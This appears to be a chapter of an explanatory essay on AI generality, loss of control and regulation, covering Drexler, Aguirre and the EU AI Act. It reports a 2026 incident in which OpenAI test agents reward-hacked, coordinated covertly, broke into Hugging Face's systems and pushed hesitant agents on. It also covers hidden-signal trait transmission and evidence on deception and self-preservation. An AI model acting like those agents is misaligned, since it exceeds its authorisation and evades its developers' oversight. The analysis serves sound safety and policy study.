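The models in these experiments only answered questions. In July 2026, agents with tools acted against their developer's intentions in the real world. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software when agents it had meant to keep apart began to cooperate, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI investigated the incident, and two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated it independently. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on a total of six days at the company. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within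 four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

The agents were trying to get test answers. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the agents used many different skills. They wrote programs, found security flaws, searched the web and read a research paper about the test they were taking. They divided the work, with some looking for flaws and others looking for passwords or coordinating the group. They rarely gave up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

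The agents' general knowledge also misled them. Most already had the test's answers, but the test's published description suggested that the scoring system would also check how they got them. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

A narrow system such as a fuzzer could not have done this, but a language model trained only for hacking might have managed nearly all of it. A fuzzer feeds random input to the program it is given. It can't read a paper, guess how someone will grade its work or ask another system for help. The hacking model would have needed to read, write, program and plan, but not to know medicine, law or French. The incident therefore required a range of related skills, but much less breadth than current general-purpose models have. It also required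 autonomy, access to shared computers, reduced safeguards and a great deal of computing power.

The cooperation resembles emergent misalignment in how it started, because a habit from one setting caused trouble in another. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised communication began when agents carried this habit into tests they were supposed to take alone. Teamwork is useful, and nobody had trained the agents to misuse it.

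Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, and when the company cleared their message board without understanding its significance, they soon built another. OpenAI was able to stop them once it understood what was happening. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents never copied their own weights out of OpenAI's computers. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited, and quoted the security researcher Joshua Saxe, who thought that the testing was routine and that the change was in how capable the models were.

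The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has long treated loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, takes the incidents of 2026 as confirmation. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that real events now support arguments that used to be theoretical. That is right about the tendency to ignore limits, for which the evidence no longer comes only from thought experiments. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a system could hold out against people who knew what it was doing and were trying to shut it down.

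### AI systems that do AI research

AlphaZero can get better at Go by playing itself, but it can't write the code for a better Go program. A language model can read research papers, suggest experiments, write the code and interpret the results. If it does this well enough, its developer can use it to build a better model, which can then do more of the work on the next one. This is a less dramatic version of the self-improvement discussed in the foom debate, since people and companies remain part of the process. Bengio and colleagues mention it as one way progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030.

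Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. The figures are better evidence of a rapid rise than of the exact share, because they are Anthropic's own and it used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led. Brookings's July 2025 claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician is now out of date.

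A share of the work also says little about speed until one considers what remains. Suppose an AI system did 26% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. The project would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. In general, if the system does a fraction f of the work in no time, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f)

At 50% automation, research goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. A system that could only program, even perfectly, would soon stop helping, because the other parts of the project would take up nearly all the time. This is a good argument that breadth matters, but only breadth across the tasks that AI research involves. Some of those tasks may still be hard to automate, because a large training run takes weeks of computer time however clever the researcher is.

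For the process to sustain itself, each improvement must also lead to further improvements that are at least as large. Suppose that a gain of one unit lets the next model find r more units, which lead to r² more, and so on. If r is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, so AI roughly doubles the original gain before the effect dies out. If r is 0.9, the total approaches 10. Growth continues without new help from people only if r reaches 1, and then only until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. A September 2026 paper by Cunningham and others found that the process was not yet self-sustaining.

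Faster research, though distinct from loss of control, would leave less time to find a fault in one model before its successor arrived. The older model would also help train the newer one.

### One fault in many places

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows how a fault might pass between models. The researchers made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on the flawed code from Betley's experiment, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained a number with sinister associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of the California penal code on murder). Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, though a person checking them would have found nothing wrong. Developers train new models on material that older models have written, so a fault could also spread this way outside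 an experiment.

Copies of a finished model share its faults without further training. If a fault appears once in a million requests, a company with 1,000 requests a day may not see it for years. Across 100 million requests a day, it will appear about 100 times, in hospitals and banks as well as in casual conversation. Agents can also pass on faulty behaviour while they work. OpenAI found that its agents did not always distrust goals they received from one another, so one agent could lead many others to pursue a bad idea.

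Shared faults are easier to correct in one respect. A company that finds the cause can update its model once, and every customer who uses it through the company's servers gets the correction. Nobody can do that for a thousand human employees with the same bad habit, or for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Buying models from different companies may help less than hoped. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Those companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may well share some faults despite having different weights.

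### Does a broader system understand people better?

Breadth could also make a system safer. Researchers once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race. The score was its only information about what people wanted. A language model asked to win the race would already have learned from descriptions of races that winning means finishing first.

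On this view, the old fear of a machine that takes orders too literally, and turns the world into paper clips when asked to make some, applies mainly to narrow optimisers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that a system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

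This is a strong reply to scenarios that depend on misunderstanding, but it doesn't address cases where a system understands the instruction and does something else. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that "the system/user asks exploit target, not external HF". It paused, and then another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A different agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. These agents had the common sense that the boat-racing program lacked, but their training had also reinforced complicated ways of cheating.

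Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that people can keep AI under control without first working out how to give it the right goals, for example by limiting what it may do and monitoring it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they object to readers who adopted their view only because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Their argument concerns how society adopts technology, so it can't be proved or refuted by how capable a particular model is.

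*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes both claims. It argues that advanced AI will spread quickly and that control without alignment will not be enough. The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI regained control by monitoring and cutting off access, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. But the incident took place during the developer's own tests, before the main model involved had any customers, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks offered no protection.

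The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues takes up a different question, which is how good the experimental evidence for loss of control is. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that appear in theoretical accounts. Three of the researchers rated how well each study measured the property, how fully it covered it, and how far the results would apply outside the laboratory. Some studies bear on several properties, so there were 25 assessments:

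| Property | Weak or strong evidence for | Weak or strong evidence against | Too poor to count | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 2 | 0 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | Speculative |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
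| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Knowledge of its own situation | 2 | 3 | 1 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 4 | 1 | 2 | Weakly plausible |

All the evidence for loss of control was weak, and Uuk and colleagues call the risk "weakly plausible". They stress that this describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the risk. In many of the studies, researchers told a model to pursue a goal above all else or put it in an artificial situation, and none of the studies was a reliable guide to behaviour in real use. Researchers are also more likely to notice striking positive results than null results, so the laboratory evidence as a whole may be even weaker.

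The ratings depend on judgement. Stricter scoring would make most of the properties speculative, while more generous scoring would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible. The review covers only models available up to the middle of 2025, so it does not include the Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke into a real company's systems without being told to. That incident provides some of what the experiments lacked. At least for reward hacking, the evidence is now better than the table indicates.

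For other properties, researchers may never get good evidence. The most realistic test of whether a system can escape and copy itself would be to let it try on the open internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues also rate each property separately, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. The argument from breadth is largely about that combination, so it is unclear how much more dangerous one system with all eight properties would be than eight systems with one each.

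## 2019 to 2026: proposals to limit or regulate generality

If part of the danger comes from combining many abilities in one system, developers could keep those abilities separate, or governments could apply stricter rules to systems that combine them. In early 2019, about a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the engineer Eric Drexler made a detailed case for keeping abilities separate.

### Drexler's bounded services

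In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, and objected to the assumption that it would be a single agent pursuing goals in the world. Each service would take a request, use a limited amount of time and computing power, return a result and stop. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could eventually do everything people expected of AGI, including developing new services.

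A bounded service can have very broad knowledge and still do one job. Drexler's main example is translation, which would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. But the task is only to turn one text into another, and a system optimised for quality and low cost would do only the work needed to translate the text it was given.

Drexler explains how separate services could add up to general ability by picturing tasks as points in a mathematical space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space. When a request arrives, a program converts it to coordinates and searches for the nearest services. Search methods from 2017 could already find 100 close matches among more than 10 million points in milliseconds. If the request falls in a region that no service covers, a slower service trains a new system to cover it.

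Suppose the space has two coordinates that measure how much a task depends on language and on law. A translation service is at (9, 1), a contract law service is at (2, 9), and a request to translate a contract is at (8, 5). The request is 4.1 units from the translation service and 7.2 from the law service, so it goes to the translation service. But translating a contract well requires knowledge of both language and law, so the two services have to work together or the system has to create a third.

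Drexler saw several safety advantages in this arrangement. Developers can choose what information each service receives and whether it keeps memory of earlier requests. They can test a service separately before using it in a larger system, and use independently built services to check one another's proposals for errors. He argued that a single agent with all these abilities would offer "no compelling value" beyond what the services already provided.

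He did not think services were inherently safe, since they could help criminals, produce addictive entertainment, or build the kind of agent he hoped to make unnecessary. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and expected someone to build such agents unless others actively prevented it.

### Why one system might win anyway

Richard Ngo, who had discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that separate services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. He also agreed that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. But he doubted whether it could compete, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something as good as a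 single agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how to split this between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. A network might learn its own internal division of labor, but people would probably not understand it. Developers who insisted on understandable parts would then be at a disadvantage, since networks trained on a whole task were already outperforming systems divided by hand.

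People also use much the same mental abilities for most tasks. If a hundred services all need to read well, teaching each one separately is wasteful. A system that could learn new jobs as quickly as people do would save even more retraining, but it would no longer be a bounded service.

Ngo expected competition to push people out of the process too. If one AI system gives better strategic advice than a company's chief executive and another carries it out better, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. Large projects would also need something to choose and coordinate the services. That coordinator would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, so this one component could pose the danger Drexler wanted to avoid.

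Language models have mostly supported Ngo's view of how to build capable systems, since a single trained model now does many jobs. But the products built on these models look more like Drexler's services. For example, a company instructs a model to handle refunds, gives it access to the order database, and may train it further on old customer conversations.

In contrast to Drexler's proposal, instructions and permissions keep the refund assistant within its job, while the underlying model still has all its other abilities. This matters for safety because a customer with a clever prompt, or an engineer who grants one permission too many, can widen the assistant's job without retraining the model.

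### What separate systems would lack

Suppose a company had a separate narrow system for each ability people want from AGI. If it would gain nothing by combining them, then "generality" is only a name for a list of skills.

One general system may cost less than many narrow ones. In an invented example, training a system costs 90 units for basic reading and reasoning skills, plus 10 units for each task. Twenty separate systems cost 2,000 units to train. A single system that does all twenty tasks learns the shared skills once, so it costs 90 + 20 × 10 = 290. But the general system is larger and costs more to run. If it costs 5 units per million requests and a narrow system costs 1, the extra running cost cancels the 1,710-unit saving after about 430 million requests.

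A company can get some of both advantages through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a large model's answers. The smaller model can then do one job cheaply. But somebody has to train the large model first, so a market full of narrow products may depend on a few very general models.

The other possible gain is the ability to do tasks that nobody listed in advance. A system with 1,000 fixed skills might be less useful than one with 100 skills that it can extend to slightly unfamiliar problems, then build on the results to solve less familiar ones. How far the system can extend its skills depends on its reliability. If each extension succeeds 80% of the time and the system can't detect and retry failures, a chain of ten succeeds only about 11% of the time.

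A regulator can require a developer to test a system for a list of skills and remove the dangerous ones. This is much less effective if the system can work out a removed skill from the ones it still has.

### Dangers that need no general agent

Limiting generality would do little to reduce some serious risks. A government could use narrow systems to recognise faces, transcribe phone calls and flag disloyal messages. Dictators have usually needed many people to do this work, some of whom might refuse. A small group may find it easier to stay in power if it needs fewer people.

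Persuasion could also suit a narrow system. Developers can collect feedback from millions of people, and this training data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. Persuading one person depends little on events elsewhere. A system built only to write political messages might therefore become very good at it without being able to do much else.

A narrow system that located submarines or mobile missile launchers could make a country doubt that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. That could encourage a first strike in a crisis. An ordinary software fault in a narrow program that controls much of an electricity grid could cause a disaster.

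Breadth may still add risk, but a law aimed only at general systems would not cover these dangers. Governments would have to deal with them through weapons treaties, infrastructure safety standards and limits on surveillance.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes rules that depend on a system's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. He treats AGI as the overlap of the three properties and expects the most acute risks where all three are high.

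He considers a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means doing tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for and learning new ones well. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the system's best tasks or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

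Aguirre's requirements become stricter as a system gains more of these properties:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
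| 3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limits on the risk of major harm, plus a permanent off switch and other controls |
| 4 | Above a fixed limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The ban in the top tier would last until countries agreed to lift it.

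Because regulation takes years to pass, Aguirre wants to change liability law first. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computing power, or was safe and controllable.

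Strict liability would give developers a stronger financial incentive to take precautions. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. If victims must prove fault and have only a 10% chance of doing so, the developer expects to pay $1 million. A precaution that costs $4 million and halves the risk would reduce its expected payments by $500,000 under this rule and by $5 million under strict liability, so the developer would profit from the precaution only under strict liability.

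Liability works only if the developer can pay. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one. Aguirre partly addresses this by proposing personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence, and criminal penalties in the worst cases. He also says liability is ultimately not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and expects regulation to take over.

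### Problems at the boundaries

Aguirre's examples show how hard it would be to apply the definition of generality. He puts GPT-4 in tier 1 because he considers it strong only in generality. He considers MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games, strong in both generality and intelligence, so it falls in tier 2 and would need registration and independent audits. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay, also lists MuZero with GPT-4 as general-purpose AI and chess programs as narrow. MuZero's method is general, but each trained copy plays only one game. A law would have to specify that "general" refers to the trained system, or it could regulate a harmless game player more strictly than a chatbot.

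Self-driving cars fit the scheme better. A car that drove better than any person would be strong in autonomy and intelligence, but its abilities would be so narrow that it would pose almost no risk of loss of control. It could still kill people, so Aguirre would keep the existing regulation without adding the stricter liability. By his definitions, however, the car would also be in tier 2, where it might face audits designed for very different dangers.

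He makes an explicit exception for narrow systems with unusually dangerous skills, writing that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is both narrow and passive. The exception is sensible, but it means a regulator can't set the tier by counting properties alone and must also consider what the system is good at.

Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that the three properties are not independent. Greatly improving one tends to improve the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. An engineer can turn a chatbot that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next step, carrying out each answer and returning the result. Since Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, many models sold as passive assistants would probably qualify.

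This matters more in 2026 than when he wrote. In early 2025, he described autonomy as the property in which AI systems lagged. Companies now routinely sell agents, so the combination he wanted to discourage has become a commercial goal. Tier 3 might soon cover most leading models, if it doesn't already, and would then do little to distinguish between them.

Aguirre's alternative resembles Drexler's. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the essay, he proposes combining AI components with ordinary software so that people can monitor how the parts work together. No component would be close to AGI, and only the combined system would be both very general and very capable. A regulator would therefore have to assess the combined system as well as its parts. Otherwise, a company could divide a dangerous agent into components, describe each as narrow, and claim that only ordinary liability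 applies.

### Limits on computing power

Aguirre's tier 4 avoids these disputes because a regulator can measure computing power without deciding what counts as general. He proposes limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Hardware running at the per-second limit would take about 116 days to reach the training limit. The count for a distilled model would include the training of the larger model it learned from, so a company could not avoid the limit by selling a smaller version.

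The limit would stop few of today's narrow systems. AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. But the limit would also fail to stop a dangerous biological model of AlphaFold's size. The United States tried to allow for this in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for one narrow kind, those trained mainly on biological sequences.

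A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing power needed to reach the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for leading general models, developers could achieve the same result with about a hundredth of the computing power after five years. The limit would then have to fall from 10^27 to about 10^25 to remain equally strict. Aguirre would let an international agency lower it, but each reduction would affect more companies and meet more opposition.

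### Taking one property away

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda that followed an international meeting of researchers, focuses on general-purpose AI, including agents that can control computers. It describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Many available methods reduce only one of Aguirre's three properties.

Developers can limit autonomy by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect anything outside. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model for easy jobs, such as summarising an email. The usual method for limiting generality is machine unlearning, or further training to suppress a particular area of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

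Unlearning hardly changes how general a model is. A model that has lost some of its knowledge of virology can still program, translate and give legal advice. But unlearning can remove the one skill an attacker lacks, which may matter more than how many other skills remain. Even this is difficult, because the same knowledge often helps defenders too.

Someone with a copy of a model can often restore knowledge that unlearning removed. Stephen Casper and colleagues observed in 2025 that even the best methods for making unlearning permanent withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Keeping the material out of the training data from the start seems to work better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in the same year that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning it later than methods applied after the initial training did.

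Filtering may not stop a model from learning skills that it can infer from harmless material. A filter can exclude detailed laboratory methods for a particular virus, but the knowledge needed for hacking is spread through ordinary programming examples. Users can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Drexler's services would have the same weakness, because an attacker could combine bounded services as easily as a business could.

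### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that makes generality a legal category. Most of the Act regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for risky uses such as screening job applicants, and requires providers of some other systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations.

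The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models with "significant generality", which the European Commission judges partly by whether training used more than 10^23 operations. Developers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to free, open-source models.

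The Act has a second test for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is, what tools it can use and how many people use it.

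Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The European and American thresholds and Aguirre's proposals cover a 10,000-fold range of computing power:

| Operations used in training | What the threshold means |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU: rough test for a general-purpose model. Former US order: reporting for biological models |
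| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk. Aguirre: registration |
| 10^26 | Former US order: reporting for other models. Aguirre: highest possible limit for the small-model exemption from strict liability |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: prohibition |

The duties for new models began to apply in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it.

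A model must count as general-purpose before it can count as having systemic risk, so these rules would not cover a narrow model for designing viruses, however dangerous it was. Other laws or the Act's rules on particular uses might cover it. Aguirre's exception for virology systems would address this case directly.

He also objects that the Act exempts military AI and does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, so a company that met the requirements could legally build either. He also thinks the EU will struggle to enforce the Act against American companies.

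### Regulating the model or its use

A more basic objection is that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation, because most risk depends on how people use them. The same model might suggest recipes and rank job applicants. Its developer can't foresee every use, and a single safety standard would be too strict for recipes or too lenient for hiring. The employer knows which applicants the model will assess, what the job requires and whether a person will check the results.

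On this view, a hospital should be responsible for medical uses of software and a bank for loan decisions, whether the software is broad or narrow. That would also avoid arguments about how many tasks make a model general. A bank could not escape the rules by replacing a language model with an old credit-scoring formula that discriminated in the same way.

The argument is convincing for harms that depend on local details, such as unfair hiring or a wrong dose of medicine, but much weaker for deliberate misuse. Someone planning a biological attack will not register as a user or carry out a risk assessment. If the model can be downloaded, its use may go undetected until the attack happens. Only the developer can filter the original training data, and it must do so before training.

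Some faults also take less work to find in the model than in each product built on it. If 10,000 companies build products on a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in web pages, it makes more sense for the developer to find and correct the fault once than for each company to discover it separately. But each company still has to decide whether its own product should be able to read web pages and send money.

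The Hugging Face incident is harder to address by regulating use, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests. A rule that applied only once a company sold its model would have come too late, and even the AI Act generally leaves out models that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Aguirre's scheme would apply earlier, since a developer would need approval before training a system strong in all three properties. However, the regulator would have to judge from a plan how general, autonomous and intelligent the system would be.
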